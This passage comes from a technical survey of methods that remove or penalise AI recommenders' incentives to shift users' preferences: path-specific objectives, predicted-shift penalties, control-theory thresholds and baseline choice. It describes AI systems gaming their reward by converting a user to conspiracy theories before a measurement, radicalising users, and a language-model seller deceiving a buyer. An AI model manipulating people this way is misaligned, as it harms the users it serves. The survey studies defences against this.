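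| Diana, tired at the start | Never nudges her | Doesn't nudge her while she is tired |

Updating helps Derek and the clickbait user, though only after the AI has made them unhappy or disillusioned. It does little for Bob if he starts out influenced. The AI shows him conspiracy theories, which keep him influenced, so he still wants more at every new measurement. Carroll and colleagues conclude that periodically retraining a reward model may not end lock-in, because the person may express the same preference again.

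Updating can also make matters worse. Suppose Bob slips from his natural state into the influenced state by chance. An AI that keeps using his initial preferences does nothing, and he returns to his natural state. An AI that updates to his new preferences starts showing him the conspiracy theories he now wants, which keeps him influenced. As in the grid, the designer must choose between protecting the original preferences from accidents and letting the person change them. The choice is harder in Bob's case because measuring his preferences does not show whether he changed his mind through reflection or by accident.

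The timing of the measurements creates a further problem if training rewards the AI for its total score across several of them. Suppose the AI takes one action a day, measures Bob's preferences at the start of each week, and maximises its total score over two weeks. Bob starts out natural. Leaving him alone earns 10 points a day, or 140 in total. But the AI could leave him alone for six days, show him a conspiracy theory on the seventh, and then show him more every day of the second week. The first week scores 60 − 100 = −40 by natural Bob's preferences. Bob is influenced by the time the AI measures him again, and the second week scores 700 by his new preferences. The total is 660, so the AI gains by converting Bob the day before it measures him.

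This AI is maximising real-time reward in weekly blocks. Under current-preference evaluation, it would plan in the first week using only natural Bob's preferences. The same second week scores −700 by those preferences, so the AI would leave him alone. Regular measurement therefore keeps the protection only if training never credits an action with scores from preferences measured after that action. Even then, an AI that plans for the next measurement has the same reason as the TI-considering agent to influence the result, because a change in Bob's measured preferences would change what the AI does next.

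## Ignoring effects that pass through the person

Current-preference evaluation stops an AI from gaining by changing how Charlie scores his drinking, but the AI can still gain by frightening him into drinking more. A path-specific objective removes this gain too. When the AI compares its options, it calculates as if Charlie will keep aiming for two units and drinking one, whatever it does to his state of mind. Frightening him then scores −1, the same as leaving him alone.

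### Delicate and robust parts of the world

Farquhar and colleagues, who proposed the method, divide the state of the world in two. The delicate state, Z, is both subtle (hard to specify a reward for) and manipulable (easily harmed by deliberate action). The robust state, S, is everything else. In their model of a recommender, users' tastes are delicate and their loyalty to the service is robust. They consider it improper for the system to try to shape tastes, but fine for it to win regular users by recommending well. The designer has to make this division before any calculation starts, and Farquhar and colleagues call it a complicated ethical decision.

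A state can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no defensible ranking of political opinions, or it may be wrong for a company to write one down. Designers may believe that some tastes are better than others but not trust themselves to say which. The law may forbid a goal that is easy to state, such as raising the price of a share. If Z is the code that computes the reward, a designer may be unable to enforce a penalty for changing it, because the changed code might no longer apply the penalty. An institution may also want a system to disregard something, as it may ask judges to apply the law without considering the political consequences.

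The designer has to remove the effect of the system's actions on Z from the calculation. Leaving Z out of the reward function is not enough, because tastes still affect clicks.

### Scoring an action

At each decision, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Choose a default action, ā, such as showing a neutral post. (How to choose it is a problem in its own right.)
2. Forecast how the delicate state would develop from the present situation if the AI took the default action. Call this forecast Z_ā.
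3. For each candidate action a, work out the total reward with the delicate state held at Z_ā throughout. The action keeps all its effects on the robust state, and later actions follow the policy π that the AI expects to use.
4. Take the action with the highest score. In the real world, the delicate state is free to change in response.
5. At the next decision, start again from the situation that actually came about.

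If U is the total reward, an ordinary agent picks the action that maximises the expected value of U_{π,a}. The path-specific agent maximises the expected value of

U_{π, Z_ā, a},

where the extra subscript means that Z takes its forecast values instead of the values that a would give it. Strictly, the objective is the difference between this score and the score of the default action. Subtracting the same amount from every candidate does not change which one wins.

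In a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), Koen Holtman illustrates the effect on a recommender. The system chooses five posts, each with a link to the next, and the user leaves as soon as they decline a link. They click on a link to a cat post with probability 50% and a link to a panda post with probability 40%, but after reading one panda post they click on every later panda link.

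| Five posts in a row | Expected clicks when opinions can change | Expected clicks with opinions held |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

Over five posts, the expected number of clicks from showing cats is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, or about 0.97. The first panda post has a 40% chance of leading to all five clicks, so showing pandas gives 0.4 × 5 = 2. If the user's opinion of pandas is held at its original value, each panda link has only a 40% chance of being clicked, and the panda total falls to about 0.66. An ordinary click-maximiser therefore shows pandas, while the path-specific one, which holds that opinion fixed, shows cats.

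### Why the control incentive disappears

Farquhar and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that this objective creates no instrumental control incentive over the delicate state, Z. Their proof uses the path test, under which such an incentive requires a directed path from the action through Z to the reward. Arrows can enter Z from the action, as when a post changes someone's tastes, or from the robust state, as when a post brings someone back more often and the extra visits change their tastes. The objective removes both kinds of arrow from the present step onwards, so no directed path from the action reaches Z.

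The arrows out of Z remain, so tastes still affect clicks in the calculation, and the AI can still learn what people like and serve it. *Incentives from a causal perspective* suggests imagining two copies of the agent's decision. The first affects the world only through a chosen variable, and the second has all the remaining effects. A path-specific objective gives the agent credit only for the second copy.

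The result rules out an incentive to preserve Z as well as one to change it. In the *Overcooked* example, the robot could gain by keeping the human away from onions, because delivering an onion would have changed what the human wanted to do next. If the robot's calculation uses a fixed forecast of those later wants, blocking the human no longer helps in this way.

The proposition requires a forecast that does not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated. It also describes an altered graph in which the agent's actions cannot affect Z. An agent that is optimal for the path-specific objective is optimal for ordinary reward in that graph. It has the incentives it would have there, although its actions in the real world can still affect Z.

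### Forgoing a gain

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route gets it there late, for a reward of 1. A short route would earn 10, but a person standing beside a river is in the way, and the agent can barge them into the water.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long route | Reward 1, and the task ends | Reward 1, and the task ends |
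| Take the short route | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the task ends |
| Barge | Person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent barges and then takes the short route, scoring a total of 10. The designer applies the path-specific objective by treating the person's position as delicate and holding it at its current value. Barging and then taking the short route now scores 0, because the person is still on the path in the calculation. The long route scores 1, so the agent takes it.

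If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, the forecast starts from that state and the agent takes the short route for a reward of 10. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with an agent that had a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes barged by accident. Its expected reward rose to 1.43 because it used the short route once the way was clear. They also scored the agents with an 11-point penalty for barging, to represent what the designer really cares about. By that measure, the standard agent gets −1, the path-specific agent 1, and the accident-prone version 0.9.

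In a case this simple, a designer could just add the penalty to the reward. The method is for cases where nobody can write the penalty down, and in those cases its response to accidents is less welcome. Suppose a recommender accidentally converts Bob to conspiracy theories. If it plans by holding his tastes fixed at their present value, it will use his new tastes from the next step on and give him what he now wants, just as the agent uses the cleared path.

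Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tried the method on two small games about deception. In one of them, a player who is either strong or weak chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent sees this choice and decides whether to attack. The player gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for the action that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). Because the player is strong nine times out of ten, the opponent attacks only if the player retreats. A weak player therefore earns 2 points by bluffing, which means defending, and 1 by retreating. During training, Sahbane and colleagues cut the arrow from the player's action to the opponent's decision. Bluffing then had no calculated benefit, and the player learned to be honest.

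In the other game, one player knows a number and the other has to bet on it. The informed player earns points only through the other's bet, and one time in ten it could earn more by misleading the other player. Cutting the arrow removed its reason to tell the truth as well as its reason to lie, so every policy scored the same and the player learned nothing. A method called shielding, which tests each new policy for deception and rejects any that fail, found the best honest policy in both games. Shielding needs a safe policy to start from and a workable definition of deception. In these one-step games, the test could check every possible case.

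### Earlier versions of the idea

Farquhar and colleagues took the calculation from causal statistics. In 2001 Judea Pearl defined the path-specific effect of one variable on another as the effect along chosen paths in a causal graph, while everything on the other paths behaves as it would if the first variable had a reference value. Medical researchers use such effects to separate the ways a treatment works. For example, *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) considers choosing treatments to maximise a drug's chemical effect while assuming that patients take it as reliably as in some reference case. The best drug by that standard might do poorly in practice if patients stop taking it because it is too unpleasant. Likewise, a path-specific score does not predict what will happen when an AI acts on it.

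Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, applied a similar calculation to AI, formalising a suggestion by Chris Olah. Let A be the AI's action, B the channel to ignore and C the outcome. If d is the AI's actual policy, Taylor scores an alternative policy d′ by drawing B as it would turn out under d, and C as it would turn out under d′ given that B. A policy is optimal if no alternative beats it when B comes from the policy itself:

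d ∈ argmax over d′ of E[U(C)], with A ~ d, A′ ~ d′, B ~ P(B | do(A)) and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

The AI's own behaviour thus serves as the default, which can lead to odd results. In a game suggested in the comments on Taylor's post, the AI outputs 0 or 1, and an opponent sees the output and copies it. The AI scores a point if the two outputs differ, so it can never score. If the AI chooses by tossing a coin, it forecasts that the opponent is equally likely to output 0 or 1. The definition holds that forecast fixed, so either output appears to earn half a point on average. Tossing a coin is therefore optimal under the definition, even though the real score is always 0.

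Another comment describes an AI that ignores useful evidence. A coin toss determines whether someone will press a button. The AI sees the coin and should make paperclips if the button will be pressed and staples otherwise. Taylor's rule sets the chance of a press at one half regardless of how the coin lands, so the AI makes whichever product has the higher reward. A recommender with this flaw would ignore Bob's announcement that he is giving up gardening. The version by Farquhar and colleagues can avoid this flaw by forecasting Z from the current state at each step, if that state includes the coin or the announcement.

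*Human Control* (2023) classes Taylor's rule, when applied to an off switch, as a special case of a path-specific objective. The AI prepares for the possibility that someone will tell it to shut down, but calculates as if it cannot change how likely that is. Farquhar and colleagues make the same kind of claim about several other methods:

| Earlier method | Delicate state | Value used in the calculation |
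|---|---|---|
| Frozen preference model | A user's tastes | The original tastes |
| Current-preference evaluation | The reward function | The present reward function |
| Counterfactual reward | The reward function | What it would have become under a default policy |
| Decoupled approval | The process that generates the reward | A separate sample from the AI's own policy |
| Context swapping | Any condition that the system could shift | The condition of another environment |

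Some rows fit less well than others. Current-preference evaluation assumes that Z does not directly affect S. This privacy assumption failed for Charlie, whose preferences changed his drinking. Freezing the scoring function is enough when the reward function is private, but for a person the calculation must also freeze the preferences that guide their behaviour. Context swapping, which Krueger, Maharaj and Leike proposed in 2020, moves each system in a population to a different environment at every step, so that it does not meet the users it has just influenced. Each system returns to the same environments after a fixed number of steps, so this weakens the control incentive but does not remove it.

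### A simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation that Krueger and colleagues had built, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, the simulation draws some users, a neural network picks an article type for each, and the user clicks with a probability set by their interest in that type. A click earns the network 1 point and makes that type of user more loyal, so they appear more often. Users also become more interested in any type of article they see, whether or not they click.

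The networks learned by ordinary gradient descent, and every 10 steps copies of the most successful networks replaced the least successful. A network could therefore do well by attracting users with predictable tastes and making those tastes even more predictable. To remove the incentive to change tastes, Farquhar and colleagues altered the score that decided which networks were copied, so that it used forecast tastes instead of actual ones. They tried three forecasts: the tastes users had at the start, the tastes they would have had after random recommendations, and tastes in which each user's favourite topic grew slightly stronger at every step.

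Over 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds, all three forecasts slowed the drift in users' tastes by similar amounts, though the random-recommendation forecast slowed it slightly more. Accuracy stayed about the same as without the method. Loyalty changed as much as before, as intended, because the designers had not treated it as delicate. The extra calculation added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping looked better early on because it slowed learning, but it later made the networks more accurate and led to more drift.

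Tastes still drifted under every version of the method, and even under random recommendations. Much of the change came from recommending accurately, because an accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly.

### Harmless side effects

A path-specific objective makes people safer only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. A stable state can still be open to deliberate manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a website that makes users type "Delete my_repo" before it erases their files. Hardly anyone will do that by accident, but it doesn't stop someone who means to. Their method suits such states because it removes deliberate attempts to change the state and relies on its stability to prevent accidental harm.

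Whether people's preferences are stable in this way is an empirical question. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because they already withstand pressure from many directions. But they also describe a case where this could fail. If the content that most interests a user, given their present views, also happens to radicalise them, a recommender that serves present interests will radicalise the user even though it gains nothing from doing so. One such example can prove that a state is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove that a state is stable. Testing with random recommendations would not be enough, because a skilled recommender's choices are far less evenly spread than random ones.

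The method thus changes what an AI intends but may leave what it causes much the same. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) proposes a test of intent. Under this test, an AI intended to affect a variable if, without that effect, the policy it chose would have done as badly as one it rejected. When the click-maximising recommender showed Bob a month of conspiracy theories, they got more clicks than gardening posts only because they changed his tastes, so by this test the AI intended to change his tastes.

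The recommender with the frozen model caused Bob's obsession with gardening but did not intend it, because its score would have been the same without the obsession. This distinction may matter for assigning blame, but it does not protect Bob.

### Changing people as if on purpose

Armstrong and Gorman argue that the remaining influence need not be random. Their example is a mobile game in which an AI picks opponents for new players and tries to increase their spending. If a new player loses to someone with an expensive weapon, they may conclude that the weapon made the difference and buy it. To remove this incentive, the designer has the AI predict purchases using the player's original ranking of the weapons.

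Suppose the AI is choosing between an opponent with a plain longsword and one with a flashier, more expensive sword that works equally well. The player learns the same thing about fighting from either match, that swords are useful. The method works in this case because the AI holds the player's original ranking fixed, so it predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword after either match and has no reason to prefer the opponent with the flashy sword.

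If the flashy sword is replaced with a mace that is just as effective but needs different skills, losing to the mace makes the player overrate it and also teaches them how to use one. These changes always occur together in the AI's data, so it can't tell whether players buy maces because they overrate them or because they know how to use them. If its model attributes the purchases to knowledge, holding the player's ranking of weapons fixed doesn't change its predictions. The AI then keeps choosing opponents with maces, and players keep overrating maces, just as they would if it were trying to mislead them.

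The problem arises because ranking and knowledge have mutual information, meaning that you can learn something about one from the other. More data may not solve it cleanly. One of many players may be an artist who pays no attention to the mace's power but buys it for its looks. That player supplies the missing combination of ranking and knowledge, and the AI may then choose everyone's opponents based on one unusual person's behavior.

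Carey and colleagues had already warned that removing an incentive over one variable means little in practice if another variable can act as a proxy for it. In reply to Armstrong and Gorman, they agreed that an agent may influence a variable as a side effect, and they adopted the word "instrumental" in "instrumental control incentive" to mark the difference. Armstrong and Gorman answered that the danger goes beyond ordinary side effects, because the system can learn to act as though it were specifically manipulating that variable. This objection also weakens the case for assuming stability. Here the side effect is the change that sells maces, whereas a side effect unrelated to the reward might go in any direction and do little harm. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the problem, which they call incentivised side effects, and leave it to future work.

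An obvious fix is to treat the player's knowledge as delicate too. Holtman shows in the comments that the same construction extends to it, and that a designer could keep separating out more variables and holding each one fixed. Each addition also weakens the AI's ability to choose opponents that increase spending, and Holtman observes that a designer willing to go that far could more easily pick opponents at random.

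## Penalising predicted shifts in preferences

A path-specific objective removes an AI's incentive to change people's preferences, but the preferences may still change as a side effect. To penalise the change itself, the designer predicts how a system would alter people's preferences and lowers its score for doing so, whether or not the system would have gained from it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues developed this method for recommenders in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They argue that every recommender influences its users, so a company that chooses one is also choosing how its users will change.

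### From clicks to preferences

The method starts from logs of past sessions. At each step t, a log contains the slate sₜ (the list of items the recommender showed) and the item xₜ that the user picked. It does not contain the user's preferences, uₜ, which nobody can observe. The method represents items and preferences as vectors. The value of an item to the user, which the paper calls engagement, is the dot product uₜ·xₜ, which is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction.

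Inferring preferences from clicks requires a choice model, a rule for how likely a user with given preferences is to pick each item. Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows this rule. They use a standard one from economics:

P(x | s, u) ∝ (share of slate s made up of items like x) × exp(β u·x).

The number β sets how closely choices follow preferences. When β is 0, the user picks from the slate at random, and when it is large, they nearly always pick the item they value most.

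The prediction then takes four steps:

1. Train a neural network to read a user's past slates and clicks and output a probability distribution over their present preferences. The choice model turns this distribution into a prediction of the next click, and training corrects the network when the prediction is wrong.
2. Let the new recommender choose a slate for a simulated user.
3. Draw a click from the network's prediction, add the slate and the click to the user's history, and repeat from step 2.
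4. Average many such runs to estimate the preferences that the new recommender would produce.

The users in the logs have already spent time with an older recommender, which may have changed their preferences. A second network therefore estimates each user's initial preferences from their later clicks. A third network uses this estimate to predict how the user's preferences would have developed under a different recommender.

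### Scoring a shift

Carroll and colleagues do not try to define a bad shift. Instead, they name some developments that they consider safe and penalise departures from them. In one safe case, the user keeps their initial preferences, u₀. In the other, the user develops "natural" preferences, nₜ, which are those they would have had with a recommender that showed random items. (Whether random items are a fair stand-in for having no recommender is a separate question.)

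If vₜ stands for the safe preferences at step t, the distance between the user's actual preferences and the safe ones is

D(u, v) = Σ E[uₜ·xₜ − vₜ·xₜ], summed over all steps,

where E is the average over chance events such as which item the user clicks. D measures how much more the user values the items they pick than they would have with the safe preferences.

Training maximises engagement minus both distances, with weights ν₁ and ν₂:

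Σ E[uₜ·xₜ] − ν₁D(u, u₀) − ν₂D(u, n).

Collecting terms gives engagement a weight of 1 − ν₁ − ν₂. If this is positive, dividing by it gives the form that the paper uses:

Σ E[uₜ·xₜ + ν₁′ u₀·xₜ + ν₂′ nₜ·xₜ].

This objective scores the same clicked items three times, by the user's actual, initial and natural preferences. The experiments give the three scores equal weight, which corresponds to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to 1/3. (The paper's pseudocode adds D to the reward, which would encourage shifts, but its text subtracts D.)

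In the experiments, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and an item's value is the cosine of the angle between it and the user's preferences. Suppose a user's preferences start at 130° and would naturally have moved to 80°. If a recommender shifts them to 270° and the user picks an item there, the item scores 1 by their actual preferences, −0.77 by their initial ones and −0.98 by their natural ones, for a total of −0.75. If the preferences stay at 130° and the user picks an item there, the scores are 1, 1 and 0.64, for a total of 2.64.

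D is negative when the items suit the safe preferences better than the actual ones, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It also depends entirely on which items the user picks. If a cooking-video recommender changed someone's politics, D would stay at zero as long as none of the videos were political.

The weights also connect the penalty to earlier methods. When both are zero, the objective is real-time reward. When ν₁ is 1 and ν₂ is 0, the objective excludes engagement and counts only the initial preferences, which brings back the risk of preference lock-in. Carroll and colleagues combine several imperfect measures to avoid relying on any one of them.

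### Results with known preference dynamics

Nobody can check an estimate of a real person's preferences against the truth, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. These users gradually adopt preferences that let them enjoy what they expect to see, and they expect future slates to resemble the latest one. Their preferences start near 130°. Their choices are most predictable when their preferences are around 270°, where β is 4, with a weaker peak at 80°, where β is 1. Predictable users produce more engagement, so a recommender that plans ahead can increase engagement by moving users' preferences to 270°. When users are shown random items, their preferences tend to drift towards 80° instead.

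The logs contained 10,000 sessions of 10 steps each, 7,500 for training and 2,500 for validation. Half of all sessions came from a recommender that picked a random theme for each slate, and the other half from one that showed an even mix of content 80% of the time. This variety makes natural preferences easier to predict than they would be from the logs of a recommender that always optimised for clicks.

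Carroll and colleagues first trained and scored recommenders on users' true preference dynamics to separate the effect of the penalty from errors in the learned model. The short-horizon recommenders considered only the current step.

| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
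| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by driving users' preferences into one region. Adding the penalty reduced its engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, and raised its combined score from 6.33 to 16.05. Its engagement was then lower than even the unpenalised short-horizon recommender's 5.71, though the paper calls the loss slight. A company that cared mainly about engagement would have little reason to add the penalty.

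The penalised systems were trained to maximise this combined score, so its increase shows that training worked, but not that users were better off. Plots of the users' preferences provide some separate evidence, since preferences stayed closer to the initial and natural ones under the penalised long-horizon system. This is an improvement only if the initial and natural preferences are the right standard.

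For the penalised long-horizon system, the score by initial preferences (6.21) is higher than engagement (5.28), so D is −0.93. The users' preferences had changed, but the items they picked suited their old preferences better than their new ones. A low D therefore does not mean preferences stayed the same.

In the short-horizon results, the penalty acts on a side effect. A recommender that considers only the current step gains nothing from a user's later preferences, but without a penalty it still pushed users towards the same region as the long-horizon system, only less strongly. The penalty raised its combined score from 9.69 to 12.90. Engagement also rose, but this may not be a general benefit, because Carroll and colleagues describe this system's behaviour under the penalty as somewhat arbitrary.

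### Results with a learned simulator

A real company would not know its users' preference dynamics, so Carroll and colleagues also trained long-horizon recommenders on sessions simulated by the learned model. They then scored all the long-horizon systems twice, once using the true dynamics and once using the model's estimates.

| Long-horizon recommender | True combined score | Estimated combined score |
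|---|---|---|
| Trained with true dynamics, no penalty | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Trained with true dynamics, penalty | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Trained in learned simulator, no penalty | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained in learned simulator, penalty | 15.52 | 15.15 |

Training in the simulator worked almost as well as training with the true dynamics. The penalty reduced engagement from 6.40 to 5.48 and raised the true combined score from 3.36 to 15.52.

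The estimates ranked both penalised systems above both unpenalised ones, as the true scores did, but reversed the order of the two penalised systems. They also made the unpenalised systems look much better than they were. For the unpenalised system trained in the simulator, most of the error came from the natural-preference score, which the model estimated at 1.48 when the true value was −1.83. A company relying on these estimates would correctly choose a penalised system but underestimate the harm an unpenalised one would do. If the true difference were smaller, an error this large could lead the company to choose an unpenalised system instead.

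The method also depends on the choice model. When Carroll and colleagues gave the network wrong values of β, its preference estimates remained nearly as accurate as exact calculations using the true dynamics, though larger errors in β made the estimates worse. A wrong choice model also predicted clicks less accurately, which a company could detect in its own data. But different preferences can lead to the same clicks, so accurate click predictions do not prove that the inferred preferences are right. The test covered only the estimates, not recommenders trained on them.

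### Penalties and cut paths

Farquhar and colleagues' method removes the path by which influencing people's preferences can increase an AI's reward. They distinguish this from training an AI to avoid influencing preferences or to keep them constant. A penalty leaves the path in place and lowers the reward when preferences are predicted to shift. A penalised recommender can still gain by changing what people want, or by preventing their preferences from changing if that keeps them clicking on items that suit their safe preferences.

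Bob's case shows how engagement can outweigh the penalty. He starts out natural and would stay that way if left alone, so his initial and natural preferences are the same. Let w be the combined weight of the two added scores, ν₁′ + ν₂′. Over H steps, his scores from the earlier example give these totals:

- leaving him alone: 10H(1 + w);
- always showing him conspiracy theories: 100(H − 2) − 100Hw.

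With w = 2, as in the experiments, the AI does best by leaving Bob alone, however long the process runs. With w = 0.5, converting him scores higher from the sixth step, with a total of 100 against 90 for leaving him alone. Even w = 2 fails if influenced Bob likes conspiracy theories enough. If he gave each step with them 1,000 points instead of 100, converting him would score higher within two steps. A path-specific objective that held his preferences at their natural values would score every such step at −100, however much influenced Bob enjoyed it.

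The penalty is also less effective against changes that strengthen an existing taste, such as Bob's gardening obsession. D counts the extra enjoyment as a shift, but with weights of 1/3, the system still keeps a third of the gain after D is subtracted. The added scores do not discourage gardening posts either, because Bob liked them from the start.

The two caps on influence in *Constructive Alignment* would replace the penalty with a limit. For a policy π and a baseline policy π₀, the influence at step t is

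Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]),

where θₜ is the person's preferences and d is a distance that the designer chooses. One cap applies to each Δ(t) and the other to their sum. No amount of engagement can buy a larger shift, but a system may use its whole allowance on whichever shift pays best. The formula also compares averages. A system that pushed people towards opposite extremes in equal numbers could leave the average where the baseline would have put it, and so pass. The proposal has no experiments behind it.

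### How much engagement a penalty can withstand

Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, can show when engagement will overwhelm a penalty. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, modelled a platform whose users influence one another and hold opinions on several related topics. For one user and one topic, let x be the user's opinion, with 0 as neutral, and r the stance of the recommended content. Leaving out a term that compares neighbouring users, the recommender minimises the total over time of

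−a·x·r + p·x² + d·(x − x_eq)² + e·r².

The weight a rewards engagement, meaning content that agrees with the user. The weight p penalises strong opinions, d penalises departures from x_eq (where the opinion would settle without the recommender), and e penalises strong content.

For any given opinion, the content that minimises this cost is r = ax/2e. Substituting it leaves (p + d − a²/4e)x², plus terms that matter less as opinions become stronger. The penalties therefore outweigh engagement at the extremes only if

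p + d > a²/4e.

If the engagement weight doubles, p + d must be four times as large to meet the condition. If the condition fails, the objective no longer guarantees that opinions stay stable. In one of Mariano and Frasca's examples, the reward for engagement exactly cancels the penalties. The optimal recommender then shows the user content more than twice as extreme as their own opinions, and those opinions become more extreme without limit. In another example, no optimal policy exists, because a recommender can always get closer to the objective's lower limit but never reach it.

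An extended version, *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), adds a penalty for content that is far from the user's present opinion. The new penalty helps by lowering the threshold that p + d must exceed. With a = 4 and e = 1, the threshold is 4 without the new penalty and falls towards a limit of 3 as that penalty grows.

These results are mathematical and assume that the platform has complete information about everyone's opinions and how they influence one another. The objective is also not neutral, because the term p·x² penalises a strong opinion even if the user reached it without the recommender.

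*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar trade-off, balancing clicks against the consumption of harmful content as users' interests change. In tests that combined real film data with simulated behaviour, its policies did better than the baselines on both goals together. The survey *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes the simpler remedy of occasionally showing users content that differs from their opinions. It calls this crude and points to newer methods that optimise engagement and polarisation together.

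### Penalising false beliefs in a language model

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied a related penalty to conversation. In one task, a language model plays a seller who wants a buyer to visit a house. Another model plays the buyer, and the experimenters track the buyer's beliefs about five features of the house.

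They compared two ways of scoring a change in belief. One counts every change, whether it makes the buyer's beliefs more or less accurate. The other, belief misalignment, takes the buyer's error at the end of the conversation, subtracts the error at the start, and divides by the number of messages the seller sent. Suppose the house has no garage and the buyer thinks there is a 50% chance of one. If the seller truthfully says in one message that there isn't, and the buyer's estimate falls to 5%, the first measure gives 0.45 and belief misalignment gives −0.45. If the seller lies and the estimate rises to 95%, both measures give 0.45. Penalising every change would therefore discourage the seller from giving the buyer even accurate information. Belief misalignment also correlated more strongly with human ratings of deception (0.79 against 0.74).

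Abdulhai and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to reduce belief misalignment in the house task. The table gives misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Supervised training on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Best reinforcement learning run | 0.40 | 0.11 |

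The best run reduced misalignment by 78% and task reward by about a quarter. Its training reward appears to have counted only misalignment, so a reward that also counted task success might balance the two differently. Supervised training on filtered dialogues roughly halved misalignment with almost no loss in task performance. As with the recommenders, the measure of success was also the training target, and the buyers were simulated.

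A seller trained this way could still talk the buyer out of wanting a garage, since the buyer's beliefs about the house would remain accurate. The penalty on beliefs can spare honest information because it compares the buyer's beliefs with the facts about the house. Preferences have no such standard, so a designer who penalises shifts in them must decide what to compare them with.

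## Choosing the comparison case for AI influence

To say that an AI changed what someone wants is to say that they would otherwise have wanted something else. A baseline specifies what would have happened otherwise, so the measured influence depends on which baseline is used. In an invented example, Nina's interest in cycling is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 when she joins a video platform, and 0.7 ten months later. Without the platform, it would have reached 0.4 because her friends had taken up cycling. With a feed of random videos, it would have reached 0.5.

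| Baseline | Nina's interest in that case | Measured influence |
|---|---|---|
| Her starting preferences | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| No platform | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Random feed | 0.5 | 0.2 |

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.5 includes the effect of Nina's friends, the 0.3 is the effect of having the platform at all, and the 0.2 is the effect of choosing videos for her instead of showing them at random. The baseline can also determine whether the platform appears to have raised or lowered her interest. If Nina had ended at 0.45, her interest would have been higher than with no platform but lower than with a random feed.

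The choice of baseline matters more once it is part of a training objective. Penalizing a platform for every departure from the baseline gives it an incentive to keep Nina at 0.2, let her reach 0.4 or bring her up to 0.5, depending on which baseline the designer chose.

### Five baselines

A person's starting preferences are the easiest baseline to use, because a designer can measure them without predicting anything. Current-preference evaluation and the recommender with the frozen model both use them. Farquhar and colleagues say that a fixed value works where designers can record it and expect it to change little. In their 2022 work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues call this baseline "very crude", since people also change their minds without a recommender's influence.

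The 2024 dynamic-reward paper by Carroll and colleagues uses inaction as the baseline. This fits the everyday idea of causing something, because changes that would have happened anyway don't count as the AI's influence. But "doing nothing" can mean several things. In their 2017 work on low-impact AI, Armstrong and Levinstein took it to mean that nobody ever switches the AI on. Other researchers use an action that has the same effect as the AI being off for one step. For Nina, the first would mean never joining the platform, and the second would mean opening it to find a blank screen. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, and they advise more caution about influence where it is especially hard to define.

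The 2022 paper uses a random policy instead. Carroll and colleagues would ideally have used an "omniscient" user who could take in all the available content and freely decide how to develop. Nobody has data on such users, so they settled for random items, which at least remove the recommender's power to choose. "Natural" therefore refers to a random feed in the 2022 paper and to inaction in the 2024 one. Nina's natural interest in cycling would be 0.5 by the 2022 definition and 0.4 by the 2024 definition.

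A random feed also influences users, in a way that depends on the platform's catalogue. A platform could therefore raise the baseline, and lower its own measured influence, by buying more cycling videos.

Farquhar and colleagues consider it most principled to forecast how preferences would develop under a default policy that designers trust. A video platform, for example, might choose a chronological feed. The forecast requires a good simulation of the whole system under a policy the platform may never have run. In their experiment, the default policy was again a random feed.

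Where designers cannot simulate that much, Farquhar and colleagues suggest a hand-written rule for how preferences usually change, such as their rule that a user's interest in their favourite topic grows slightly at every step. Such a rule takes little computation, but its accuracy depends on how well the designer understands how people change. Nina's baseline would be below 0.2 under a rule that interests fade and above 0.2 under a rule that they grow.

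### Lessons from research on side effects

Researchers who study side effects face the same choice. A side effect in this sense is a disruption that the reward function fails to mention, such as a vase that a robot breaks while carrying a box across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a penalty from the task reward at each step:

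r(sₜ, aₜ) − β·d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁),

where s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state is from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They then trained agents in small grid worlds with different baselines and distance measures.

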